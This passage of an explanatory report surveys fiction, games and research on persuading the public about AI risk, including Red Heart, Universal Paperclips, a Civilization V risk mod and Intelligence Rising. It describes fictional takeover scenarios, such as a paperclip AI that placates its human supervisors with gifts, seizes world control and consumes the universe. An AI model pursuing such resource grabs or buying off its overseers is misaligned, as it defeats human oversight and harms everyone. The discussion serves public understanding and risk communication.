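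The prose is full of technical jargon and jokes about research culture, which limits its audience. Some expert readers also had objections. One asked why, if computing had become so cheap, slightly simpler systems had not already taken over the world, and thought that some of the research references added nothing to the plot. Outside the AI safety forums, *Clippy²*, a post on the discussion site Scanalyst, summarized the story and stressed that it assumes only software and supercomputers that already exist. Another reader concluded that humanity already behaves like Clippy by replacing rain forest with cattle farms.

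### Max Harms and a novel about obedience

Max Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. His novel *Red Heart* (2025) dramatizes his proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only fundamental goal. A corrigible AI lets the people responsible for it correct it, retrain it or switch it off. Harms argues that any other fundamental goal could give the AI a reason to resist. He said in an interview that almost nobody has tested the proposal in practice.

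In the novel, Chen Bai, an American spy, joins a secret Chinese government project to build AGI, where his official job is to make sure that the system, Yunna, has the right values. Yunna's core value is corrigibility, a willingness to let one person, her "principal", understand and change her. *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, a review on LessWrong, describes a scene in which Chen Bai says something embarrassing and asks her not to pass it on. She answers that she will report both the remark and his attempt to keep it secret. The scene explains corrigibility quickly and shows why it is a serious problem for a spy, because a machine that hides nothing from its principal cannot keep other people's secrets.

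Bayesian Investor, reviewing the novel *Red Heart* in a 2025 blog post, compared it to early James Bond films but found it more intellectually sophisticated. The reviewer judged its account of corrigibility decent but no substitute for technical writing, and wanted more discussion of whom such an AI should obey. An AI that accepts every correction from one person gives that person enormous power, and the novel implies, without much argument, that sharing control among many people may be impossible.

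The LessWrong reviewer doubted that anyone knew how to give an AI this value. A commenter replied that developers can already instill some goals, and that the parts of a system with the goal of being corrigible could help overcome the parts without it. The reviewer was unconvinced because the reply assumes that developers can create parts with that goal, which a novelist can make part of the premise.

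The same reviewer thought *Red Heart* would make an ordinary reader take AI risk more seriously than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a much more popular nonfiction book, would. The novel avoids bioweapons and boiling oceans, and Yunna seems like an opponent the hero might beat. Another commenter objected that a real superintelligence would be beatable only in the sense that he himself could, in theory, beat Magnus Carlsen at chess. If so, Harms made the threat easier to believe partly by making it weaker, as the makers of *2001* did with HAL.

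Harms sells *Red Heart* commercially, and Barnes & Noble lists the hardcover at $23.99. It is unclear whether anyone else helped pay for the book. He planned to direct a full-cast audiobook with AI-generated voices. The book's page on NetGalley, a site for early reviewers, carries praise from two alignment researchers and from a "Zhang San, Senior AI Executive". Zhang San is the Chinese equivalent of John Doe, so the name is presumably a pseudonym. Another favorable reviewer disclosed that he was a friend of Harms and had ideological reasons to promote fiction about AI safety.

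Readers outside this circle were slow to notice the book. Soon after publication it had one review on Goodreads, while *Crystal Society*, the first novel in Harms's earlier series, had 81. *Crystal Society* also starts from a technical question, what happens when an AI's goals conflict, and its narrator is one of several minds with different goals that share a single robot. The LessWrong reviewer loved the newer book and took its obscurity as evidence that good books don't always find readers. Review counts don't measure sales, but they suggest that AI safety experts can write fiction that pleases one another without reaching many other readers.

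The community gives its authors free feedback on drafts. Karl von Wendt, who later won an FLI prize for *The Great Plan*, wrote a novel in German about a psychologist at a company racing to build AGI, then translated it himself. In *Virtua*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thanked the readers who had commented on an earlier version and said he would publish the final one through Amazon's self-publishing service. Readers from the community can catch technical mistakes but may not notice where a newcomer would get lost.

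### The player as the optimizer

A plot shows one sequence of events, and a skeptical reader can always suspect that the author made the characters foolish to get the desired ending. Players of a game make the decisions themselves, so if they try to do well and still cause a disaster, they have less reason to blame someone else's stupidity. They can still blame the designer, who chose what each decision leads to. In the Y Combinator podcast interview *Frank Lantz* (2018), Lantz, then director of New York University's Game Center, called games "the aesthetic form of thinking and doing".

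Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game, on October 9, 2017. He had begun it to teach himself JavaScript. The player is the AI in Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, which goes back to his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, according to Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips reveals why AI could be*.

The game opens with a little text and a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells paperclips, then buys machines that make them automatically and upgrades until the factory almost runs itself. Money and computing power are useful only for making more paperclips. The player also keeps the AI's human supervisors content with increasingly large gifts, worth millions of dollars. HypnoDrones later bring the world under the AI's control. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes them as advertising by an unexplained but extremely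 powerful method. Self-copying space probes follow, and the game ends when the universe has been used up.

At first, most players probably just want the number to go up, with no wish to destroy humanity. At each stage, the obvious next purchase raises the number. By the time they take over the world, they have practiced instrumental convergence for hours, perhaps without knowing the term. A film character could explain that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather money and power, but players of the game discover this by wanting the money themselves.

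The game is less informative about whether anyone will build such an AI. Lantz's rules give the player a single goal and a clear path to total power, and nobody in the game can stop the factory. Players can learn what would follow from those assumptions, but the game gives them no new evidence that the assumptions are true.

About 450,000 people played Universal Paperclips in its first 11 days. Vice's writer called it "funny and very addictive" and described a friend who had watched the figure for "universe explored" sit at zero for a long time. When it began to climb, the friend became unexpectedly emotional and asked the writer to hold his hand. Rhizome's critic felt more like an amateur researcher lending the AI a computer than like the AI itself. Neither writer needed an introduction to alignment research to enjoy the game. One forum commenter thought the absurdity of paperclips helps,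 because more realistic stories look like the familiar ones about evil robots and tricky genies.

### The risk counter in *Civilization V*

Three months later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge released its own game about superintelligence. It was a mod, or unofficial add-on, for *Civilization V*, a game in which players lead rival civilizations through history. CSER researcher Shahar Avin managed the project and Shai Shapira developed the mod. Avin said in MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat* that the team wanted to test its own understanding of the risk and see how players responded to it. He also told CSER that games were an excellent way to bring a complex message to a wide audience.

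Players normally win the scientific victory by sending a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. In the mod, they have to accumulate AI research points instead, which certain buildings produce. Every research center on the map also adds to a shared risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everybody loses. Players can build safety centers to slow the counter, but these become available only after the research centers do.

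If each research center added one point per turn, eight centers would end the world in 100 turns and ten would end it in 80. A player who built the extra two would keep all the research they produced, but every civilization would lose 20 turns. The rules therefore reward each player for taking a risk that everyone bears, an incentive that a film would need several scenes of diplomacy to explain. The usual argument for why competing countries might build dangerous AI, even if none of them wants a catastrophe, is that they face the same incentive.

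The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* avoided the pressure easily. He was so far ahead of his rivals when AI appeared that he could wait for the safety centers, and he had no use for military AI, which would have strengthened his army but increased the risk. He put much of this down to the difficulty setting he had chosen. He might have learned something different from a closely matched game, so the mod's argument depended on how well its audience played.

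He also objected to the visible limit of 800. Nobody knows when real AI will become uncontrollable, and he considered this uncertainty the best reason to begin safety work early. But he admitted that losing a long game at an unpredictable moment would not be much fun. A designer could compromise by choosing the limit at random and telling players only its likely range. The reviewer found the mod's main explanations in the in-game encyclopedia only after finishing the game and feared most players would miss them.

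He loved the idea but concluded that the mod didn't quite work as either entertainment or education. Mike Cook, who built a game-designing AI called Angelina, was harsher and thought it felt more like "a branding activity for the lab". *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), a post on the community site MetaFilter, drew more readers to Cook's criticism. Press coverage publicized the mod beyond Cambridge, but only people who owned *Civilization V* could play it, and they had to reach the late stages of a long game before AI mattered.

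### Two games honored by FLI

The games that received honorable mentions in FLI's 2024 contest also show how hard it is to put an argument into rules. In *Ctrl+Cmd*, made by a team of seven in the Philippines, the player runs a technology company and has to improve its AI while balancing the effects on society. According to FLI, one judge enjoyed the game but could not work out why nearly every technical advance lowered the score for "benefit to humanity". Without an explanation, a player can't tell whether the designers believed that progress has this effect or set the numbers badly.

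*This Is Not A Game*, by the Dutch writer Jurgen Gravestein, is a humorous, retro-style quiz about the myths, hopes and risks of superintelligence. Players who answer wrongly can continue from the same question. A quiz is easier to check for accuracy because it states its claims in words, but players learn them much as they would from an illustrated article. One judge also wanted more explanation after each correct answer.

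### *Intelligence Rising*

In Avin's other game, the opponents are people instead of computers. He got the idea in 2017 while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he joined a three-person role-play about AI that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. He developed the game with researchers from several universities, helped by a seed grant. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen it since 2022.

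Four to 12 people usually play, as political leaders and their advisers or as the heads of technology companies. They typically form four teams, which represent governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI. A game often lasts five to seven rounds, each covering two years. Players choose research and policies, and can act openly or in secret. In the early versions, an expert facilitator decided the results of their choices. Later versions have fixed powers and resources, a set of technologies to develop and random events, which make sessions more consistent and easier to run.

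Playing with people allows arguments that the *Civilization* mod could not include. A player can promise to slow down and then lie about it, or refuse a sensible treaty because the other team broke the last one. But people need time to build and lose trust. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the team had tried hard to shorten the game from its usual four or five hours, but "it just doesn't work". An abbreviated version still takes about three hours. The team also made an online version but found the results less instructive.

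*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects facilitators' experience from 43 games over four years. In these games, races between teams made the simulated world less stable, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with governments'. International cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

These patterns are weak evidence about how real governments and companies would behave. Mistakes with a simulated AI have no real consequences, and players who have given up an afternoon may want to see what happens. The early version usually continued until an AI had transformed the world, so caution could delay that ending but not prevent it. The designers who reported the patterns also wrote the game's rules. Their surveys before and after a session can show whether players changed their minds, but not whether they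 later made different decisions at work.

At the usual group size, 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* would have involved between about 170 and 520 people. *Universal Paperclips* reached more people than that in its first day, if its early players were spread even roughly evenly over time. But *Intelligence Rising* is meant for people who make decisions about AI, and its players have included doctoral students in AI and staff at leading AI laboratories. One of them might eventually influence policy more than thousands of players of a browser game, which is why the designers can justify spending half a day on a dozen players.

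The charity has since worked with institutions it wants to teach. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes a June session in which the charity, Google DeepMind and a British government research agency presented *Science 2030*, a role-play about AI's effect on science over the next five years. An AI company can support a game on that subject more easily than one in which its own product might end the world.

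A 2026 documentary is also called *Intelligence Rising*, but SXSW London's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) page credits the film's war game to Marc Warner, who runs the AI company Faculty. The players include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the retired US general Stanley McChrystal and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both CSER and FLI. CPH:DOX's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) page lists the film's premiere at the Copenhagen festival in March.

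Filming a game lets many more people see it, but viewers don't make the decisions. Rubashevska (2026), reviewing *Intelligence Rising* for a Spanish culture magazine, complained that the film's shimmering lights and ominous music left viewers little room to think about the arguments. She also suspected that the cameras changed how the players behaved. The filmmakers call the film a rehearsal and "not a warning about AI". They are raising money on Creative Visions' *Intelligence Rising* page to show the film to decision-makers and run more war games, so they too seem to think that watching it is not enough.

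### What Lantz's game implies for outreach

Nobody in the AI safety community recruited Lantz. He wanted to practice programming, and made a game from the paperclip example 14 years after Bostrom published it. The game became the most widely played work discussed here. Lantz didn't share the gloom of many people who use the example. When Bailiwick Express asked whether he was pessimistic about AI, he replied, "No, I'm an optimist", and added that many people misunderstood Bostrom's point. A sponsor that wanted a clear warning might have chosen someone else, or asked Lantz to add an explanation that would have spoiled the game's joke.

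Lantz's success suggests that safety groups should put some effort into publishing ideas that strangers can use without help. The paperclip example suited him because it has a goal and a number to increase, and a clicking game needs little else. Corrigibility has no such number, and Harms needed a novel with a spy plot to make it dramatic. Groups could look for similarly compact examples of other risks and let designers develop them independently.

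They could not plan on a result like Lantz's, though. Many other designers must have heard of the paperclip machine and made nothing from it, and nobody counts them. One forum contributor thought the success of any one story about existential risk was mostly luck, although knowing a publisher or a director would help. This is a reason to keep using older routes, such as advising television writers. An adviser may get only a sentence into an episode, but the program already has viewers.

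Another unrecruited artist, the young filmmaker Alberto Roldán, found Lantz's game through a link on Facebook and asked Lantz about turning it into a feature film. He nearly finished a draft of the script and interested several producers. The game has almost no human characters, so Roldán had to invent them. He thought the people accepting the AI's multimillion-dollar gifts would be the very rich heads of technology companies.

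## What stories change in their audiences

*Slaughterbots* drew tens of millions of views, but nobody knows how many viewers changed their minds. A story about AI risk can affect awareness (whether people have heard of the danger), belief (whether they think it is real or likely), concern (how much it worries them compared with other problems), and action (what they do about it). One of these can change without the others. For example, a viewer may learn from a film that some researchers fear extinction but decide that the researchers are wrong, or may accept the whole argument and still worry more about paying the rent.

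View counts don't measure any of the four. A platform adds a view when somebody starts a video, and may add another when the same person returns. The total includes people who left early, already agreed with the film or hated it.

### Transportation and identification

Psychologists have two main explanations for why a story might persuade someone who resists an argument. The first is transportation, or absorption in the story. People tend to argue back when they notice that somebody wants to change their minds, and the theory holds that absorbed people notice this less and argue less. The second is identification, in which the audience temporarily takes on a character's point of view. Viewers may then try out the character's opinions or copy behavior that turns out well for the character.

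Experiments have given inconsistent results on whether people identify more with characters who resemble them, according to *The effect of audience–character similarity on identification with narrative characters*, a meta-analysis of 39 studies. Writers often assume that resemblance helps. Suzy Shepherd relied on a similar assumption in *Writing Doom* when she varied the ages and interests of the characters around the table.

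*Writing Doom* also fits the transportation theory awkwardly. Its characters spend most of the film raising objections, so viewers hear their own counterarguments answered instead of forgetting to make them. If the film persuades people, it may do so partly through argument, as a good debate does.

### How large the effects are

The newest meta-analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), combined 77 experiments on films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, with 24,380 participants in all. The effects below are in standard deviations and come from the 63 experiments that compared people who received a story with people who received nothing or an unrelated message.

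| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behavior | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Priorities | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Perceived social norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |

An effect of 0.28 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile, a respectable result for one film. Braddock and Dillard's earlier meta-analysis (2016) found correlations of 0.17 to 0.23, or somewhat larger effects of roughly 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations.

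AI safety groups will probably see smaller effects than the averages in the table. Effects were largest in laboratories (0.32), where participants have little else to do, and much smaller in field experiments (0.11), where the confidence interval included zero. Watching a short film on YouTube is more like the field experiments than the laboratory ones. Only four studies measured priorities, the outcome closest to what campaigners mean by concern.

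Stories made to educate had almost the same average effect (0.23) as stories made to entertain (0.24), so an educational purpose doesn't seem to weaken a story's effect. However, researchers tested the two kinds on different topics and in different settings. Stories had no clear advantage over factual messages with the same content. The best estimate favored stories by 0.23, but it came from 14 experiments, and the true difference could easily be zero. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that they attract people who would never sit through a lecture. None of the experiments comparing stories with factual messages tested this, because participants couldn't choose whether to watch.

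### *The Day After* and *WarGames*

Campaigners often cite *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, as an example of a film that changed history. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilize the public over AI risk, lists it first among films that succeeded in "raising the salience of an issue".

About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast of *The Day After* on November 20, 1983. President Ronald Reagan had seen a tape at Camp David the month before, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." He added that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The diary is good evidence that the film concerned him, but weaker evidence that it changed his beliefs, since he already held both views. Admirers of the film also connect it with the arms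 treaty that Reagan signed in 1987, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader who also wanted a treaty.

William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*, and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy. Many viewers had presumably feared nuclear war already. The film may have made them think about it more that week, but a question about policy would not measure that.

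The case for *WarGames* is stronger, though it concerns computer security more than nuclear war. In the film, also from 1983, a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a war. Reagan watched it that June and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could happen. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, the general came back a week later and said the problem was much worse than the president thought. Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers the following year. The film prompted officials to investigate, and they found a real weakness. Its most important effect came through one viewer, so a survey of the audience would have missed it.

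The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its 2023 Future of Life Award to people who made the two films, for reducing the risk of nuclear war through storytelling. The award fits FLI's own work, which includes commissioning films. But campaigners can't plan for a president to watch a film, and nobody records the alarming films that presidents saw and forgot, so it is unclear how often such films influence them.

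### Killer robots and other science fiction

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested whether science fiction explains why Americans oppose autonomous weapons. They described the experiment in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. The researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, which reminded them of the films, and half answered them afterward. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

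Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Carpenter and Young concluded that most of the opposition came from worries about the weapons themselves.

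The result counts against the idea that a Terminator picture in a news story frightens the average reader. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a film like *Slaughterbots*, because the participants didn't watch anything. The link with heavy viewing could also arise because people who distrust technology enjoy films about its dangers.

A survey by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin has a similar limit. In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans where they got their information about AI and what they thought it could do (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). Those who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world.

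People's beliefs about AI were more closely related to their opinion of the films than to their viewing habits. Among those who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 24% believed an AI takeover was possible, against 19% of those who disagreed. The researchers call the relationship significant, but the gap between those two groups alone could be due to chance. The other differences were larger. People who found the portrayals realistic were nearly three times as likely to be optimistic about AI, and less likely to think it could replace jobs or run surveillance. The study shows only that some beliefs about films and beliefs about AI are correlated, though Scientific American cited it as showing that entertainment "strongly shapes" perceptions of AI.

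Interviews suggest a subtler influence, in which films give viewers pictures of a danger without convincing most of them that it will arrive in that form. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter asked 60 university students in Budapest to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what they expected to happen. The students described bad futures easily, often by naming *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, even though 45 of them did not like science fiction. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. But they rarely treated the films as predictions, and tended to expect milder versions of the same problems.

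### How long climate stories last

Researchers have tested climate fiction more thoroughly than fiction about AI. In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson describes three of his studies, including an experiment with colleagues at Yale and elsewhere. Participants in the experiment read one of three short stories, assigned at random. Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter" takes place in a future American Southwest ruined by drought. In Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a skeptical businessman discusses global warming with a scientist on a plane. The control group read a David Foster Wallace story without environmental themes.

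Weber's *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* (2024) reports that Schneider-Mayerson recruited more than 2,000 people, though a later paper gives the sample as 1,671. All were already "concerned" or "cautious" about global warming, so the experiment left out the firmest skeptics. Both climate stories made readers more worried and more likely to expect droughts, poverty and refugees. The effects were small to medium, and about the same for both stories despite their different styles. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* reports that absorption in the story and identification with its characters accounted for part of the change.

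A month later the effects were no longer statistically significant. Schneider-Mayerson expects novels and repeated exposure to have more effect, and thinks the effect of one short story is a lower limit. Longer works may have more effect, but the participants had agreed to read whatever they received, while ordinary readers can stop after a page.

Television's effects may last a little longer. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact*, a randomized trial with 1,014 people, tested a climate episode of *Madam Secretary*, the series that later aired "Killer Robots". Participants answered surveys before the episode, immediately afterward, three to five days later and seven to ten days later. The gains shrank over time but often lasted until the final survey. *Small Screen, Big Impact*, by Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues, reports that many of the shifts from a *Madam Secretary* episode persisted for two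 weeks. In the 2025 meta-analysis, most studies that measured both early and late effects found a decline.

Action is harder to measure because people exaggerate their good intentions. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) therefore used real money in an experiment with 1,085 British adults. Participants could give part of their £1 payment to an environmental charity, and the researchers multiplied and paid out the choices of five people drawn at random. One group first watched a five-and-a-half-minute animated film about a man who eats a vegan lunch and signs a petition at work. This group gave 47 pence on average, compared with 39 pence in the control group. The text and audio versions of the story had no such effect, and the overall comparison between formats was only marginally significant, so the result needs repeating.

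Reading George's story did not change support for a list of 10 climate policies, which was 4.45 on a seven-point scale among both its readers and the control group. A factual text based on a United Nations climate report raised support to 4.78. This result is discouraging for AI safety groups because they mostly want support for laws and treaties.

Even readers who are moved to act may do something useless. A teacher in Texas told Schneider-Mayerson that Barbara Kingsolver's novel *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her values and priorities, and that she then started using recyclable shopping bags. Other readers drew a lesson the author didn't intend. Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife* is sympathetic to climate migrants, but a cashier in Pennsylvania who called himself very liberal finished it frightened of what thirsty people might do to him.

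*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. A group that pays for stories about reckless AI companies has reason to check whether those stories have the same side effect.

### Tests of AI-risk messages

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about extinction risks, has run the most direct tests of messages about AI. In April 2023 it surveyed 350 Americans in seven groups of 50, each of which read or watched one news item. The Existential Risk Observatory measured three outcomes before and after:

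- For awareness, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Between about 30% and 52% of each group added AI to the list or ranked it higher afterward.
- For belief, they estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction. The average rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points.
- For concern, they rated their worry from 0 to 10. The average rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points.

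Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time article, which argued for shutting down AI development, produced the largest rise in belief. The Economist raised awareness the most and tied with a CNN interview for the largest rise in concern.

These changes are large, but the method makes large changes likely. Someone who has just read an article about AI and extinction will naturally write "AI" when asked the same question again a few minutes later. None of the seven items was fiction, and the study had no control group or later survey. The Observatory itself asked for studies of longer-term effects.

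The awareness question has since become more useful for tracking public opinion over time. The share of Americans who name AI without prompting was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in a 2026 survey, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The question mixes awareness with belief, since a person who knows the argument but thinks it weak will list three other dangers. The Observatory also calls it a rough measure, with samples of about 300, but a rise from 7% to 34% is too large to be sampling error. The Observatory attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems, and does not credit any film. Anyone who surveyed the public before and after a film in 2026 without a control group could have mistaken this trend for the film's effect.

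Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested a new way to make distant risks feel more personal. People wrote a story about their own lives under a future policy, with AI supplying details. In two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 participants, the risk felt closer to these writers than to people who read an expert's short scenario, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The topics were science funding and satellite security, so the method has not been tested on a risk as strange as misalignment.

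No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a story written to warn about misaligned AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could have run such an experiment using any of its prizewinning entries.

### Audiences that choose themselves

Without random assignment, researchers can only compare people who chose a story with people who didn't, and the two groups usually differed beforehand. Schneider-Mayerson (2018) surveyed 161 readers of climate novels and found them younger, more liberal and more concerned about the climate than nonreaders. Attributing all of that concern to the novels would greatly overestimate their effect.

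Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* reports a survey of 2,045 Americans, taken a few months after the release of *Don't Look Up*, a satire in which politicians ignore an approaching comet. Among both Republicans and Democrats, viewers who had been deeply engaged with the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes. Their absorption in the film may have persuaded them, or people who already cared about the climate may have found it easier to become absorbed in a film that matched their views.

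Events about AI risk attract an even more unusual audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a March 2026 talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 attendees who completed surveys both before and after the event gave a median estimate of 70% afterward for the chance of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development. A random sample of the public would rarely give a median close to that.

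### A trial for one short film

*Writing Doom* would be a good film to test because it is finished, free and short. Researchers would first survey a broad sample of adults on several public issues, including AI, to hide the study's purpose. Two weeks later, they would randomly assign each person to watch one of three videos of the same length: the film, a lecture that makes the same arguments, or an unrelated drama. Comparing the film with the lecture would show whether the story had any effect beyond that of its arguments.

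A control drama with a harmless chatbot in it would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of merely thinking about AI. Researchers used a similar control in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which gave AI experts different readings on AI safety and gave the comparison group a magazine article about AI that left out existential risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes another useful precaution, an extra group that reads openly alarming articles. If even those articles didn't change the survey answers, the survey would probably be too insensitive to detect the effect of a film.

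Each of the four outcomes needs its own question, asked immediately after the video and again a month later:

| Outcome | What researchers would ask or record |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether the person has heard the argument that AI could cause extinction, and can explain it |
| Belief | The person's estimate of the chance, and whether a dangerous AI would have to hate people |
| Concern | Where AI ranks among ten national problems |
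| Action | How much of a small bonus the person gives to an AI safety charity, and whether they send a letter to a legislator |

The question about hatred would test whether people expect a malicious machine, as Javorsky complains. Another question, on whether violence against AI companies could be justified, would check whether the stories make audiences more accepting of violence, a side effect of dystopian fiction.

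Before assigning the videos, researchers would also ask participants which of the three they would choose to watch. They could then compare the film's effect on people who wanted to see it with its effect on people who didn't, and learn how many more people would choose the film than the lecture.

Each of the three groups would need about 1,300 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, the average in field experiments. If a quarter of the participants dropped out before the last survey, researchers would have to recruit 5,200 people to finish with 3,900. At $10 each, that would cost $52,000, less than FLI paid in prizes for the contest that "Writing Doom" won.

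Suppose the film and the lecture changed minds equally, but three times as many people wanted to watch the film. The film's advantage over the lecture would be its reach, and a sponsor should spend more on distribution. If both effects had disappeared after a month, a sponsor would have reason to pay for a series instead of another single film.

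## Hopeful visions or cautionary tales

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded both films about killer drones and contests about pleasant futures. People disagree about which kind of story does more good. Advocates of hopeful stories say that people need a goal to work toward, and that fear without a remedy leaves them resigned. Critics say that a pleasant future can hide an unsolved problem, and that people rarely act quickly unless they can see a danger.

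### What each side argues

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued for hopeful visions in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. Anyone who wants to steer technology in a good direction must "know what we're aiming for", it wrote, and too few people were working out what a good future might contain. FLI also doubted that reassurance could undo a frightening picture, because telling people they can lower the odds of a disaster gives them no reason to accept any risk, whereas showing them the benefits might. This argument suits FLI less well now than it did in 2022, because FLI has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence and so presumably wants the public to refuse some of the risk.

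Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Scientific American that "you can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," and that people can't build good futures without imagining them either. Her point about risks is also an argument for warnings. Kate Folb, whose program ran the Blue Sky contest with FLI, complained to the magazine that there were "very few depictions of a greener, safer, more just future."

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that entrants would assume convenient facts and feared that the contest would become "a tool for self-deception". Another commenter expected stories written under FLI's rules to "actively communicate wrong assumptions". If readers conclude that AI will be easy to control, they have less reason to support safety research or new laws.

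Another argument for cautionary tales is that the public ranks existential risk below more familiar worries such as job losses, and a story in which everything turns out well is unlikely to change that. FLI's 2024 contest on the risks of superintelligence fits this argument.

### What research on fear appeals found

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, about the same as the average effect of a story on attitudes.

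The messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends, that doing it will help, or both. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, although some theories predict that they will without an efficacy statement. They also found larger effects when a message presented the danger as severe and likely to affect the audience personally, which supports the case for vivid warnings.

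An earlier review, Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), was less reassuring. It found that strong fear combined with strong efficacy messages changed behavior the most, but that fear could also produce "defensive avoidance or reactance", in which people stop thinking about the danger or resist the message. The two results are compatible, since a message can persuade most of an audience and still drive some people away. Frightening stories therefore risk causing resignation, but the evidence doesn't show that they usually do.

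By this standard, FLI's second *Slaughterbots* film was better designed than the first. The first warned that time was running out, while the second told viewers which weapons governments should ban. *Writing Doom* gives its audience much less to do, since it mentions stopping the race to superintelligence only near the end.

Fear appeals worked better for actions people take once, such as getting a vaccine, than for habits such as exercise. This gives AI campaigners an advantage, because signing a petition is a single act. But a vaccine protects the person who gets it, whereas a petition protects nobody unless governments respond. A film could honestly assure viewers that they are able to sign, but not that their signatures would work.

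The fear research doesn't show whether hope would work better. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether fear appeals were more effective than their comparison conditions, not whether a vision of a good future would have persuaded more people. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how frightened participants were. Messages in 89 of the 248 mentioned death, but people warned about breast cancer can see a doctor and book a test, and a warning about human extinction offers no similar step.

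### Suzy Shepherd and stories about prevention

Suzy Shepherd made her 2026 film *Seat at the Table*, about a girl who visits her father's AI company, for people who know fairly little about AI. In the forum post announcing it, she wrote that AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". She added that the usual alternative, exciting people about how good the future could be, "does almost nothing for me, for some reason". For her next project, she wants to try "making prevention sexy".

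She hasn't described the plot, and said she might change her plan if *Seat at the Table* flopped. But a prevention story fits the fear research better than a utopia or a story that ends in extinction, because it can show both a serious danger and people doing something about it. The approach also resembles Jay Winsten's designated-driver campaign, which made the sober driver attractive instead of showing more crashes.

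Successful prevention is hard to film because the disaster never happens. Writers can get around this by showing the audience how close it came, as *WarGames* does. A harder problem is that most viewers don't work at AI companies, so they can't copy an engineer who refuses to release a model. A story about voters who force a legislature to act would be less glamorous but would give them a more useful example.

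Shepherd has not formally tested any of this. She asked readers to show the film to people who knew little about AI and report what they said, because it is "always hard to gauge what effect a film is having". Such reports had helped her after *Writing Doom*. These reports can reveal a confusing scene, but her readers' friends are unlikely to be a typical audience.

### An experiment on what users expect from a chatbot

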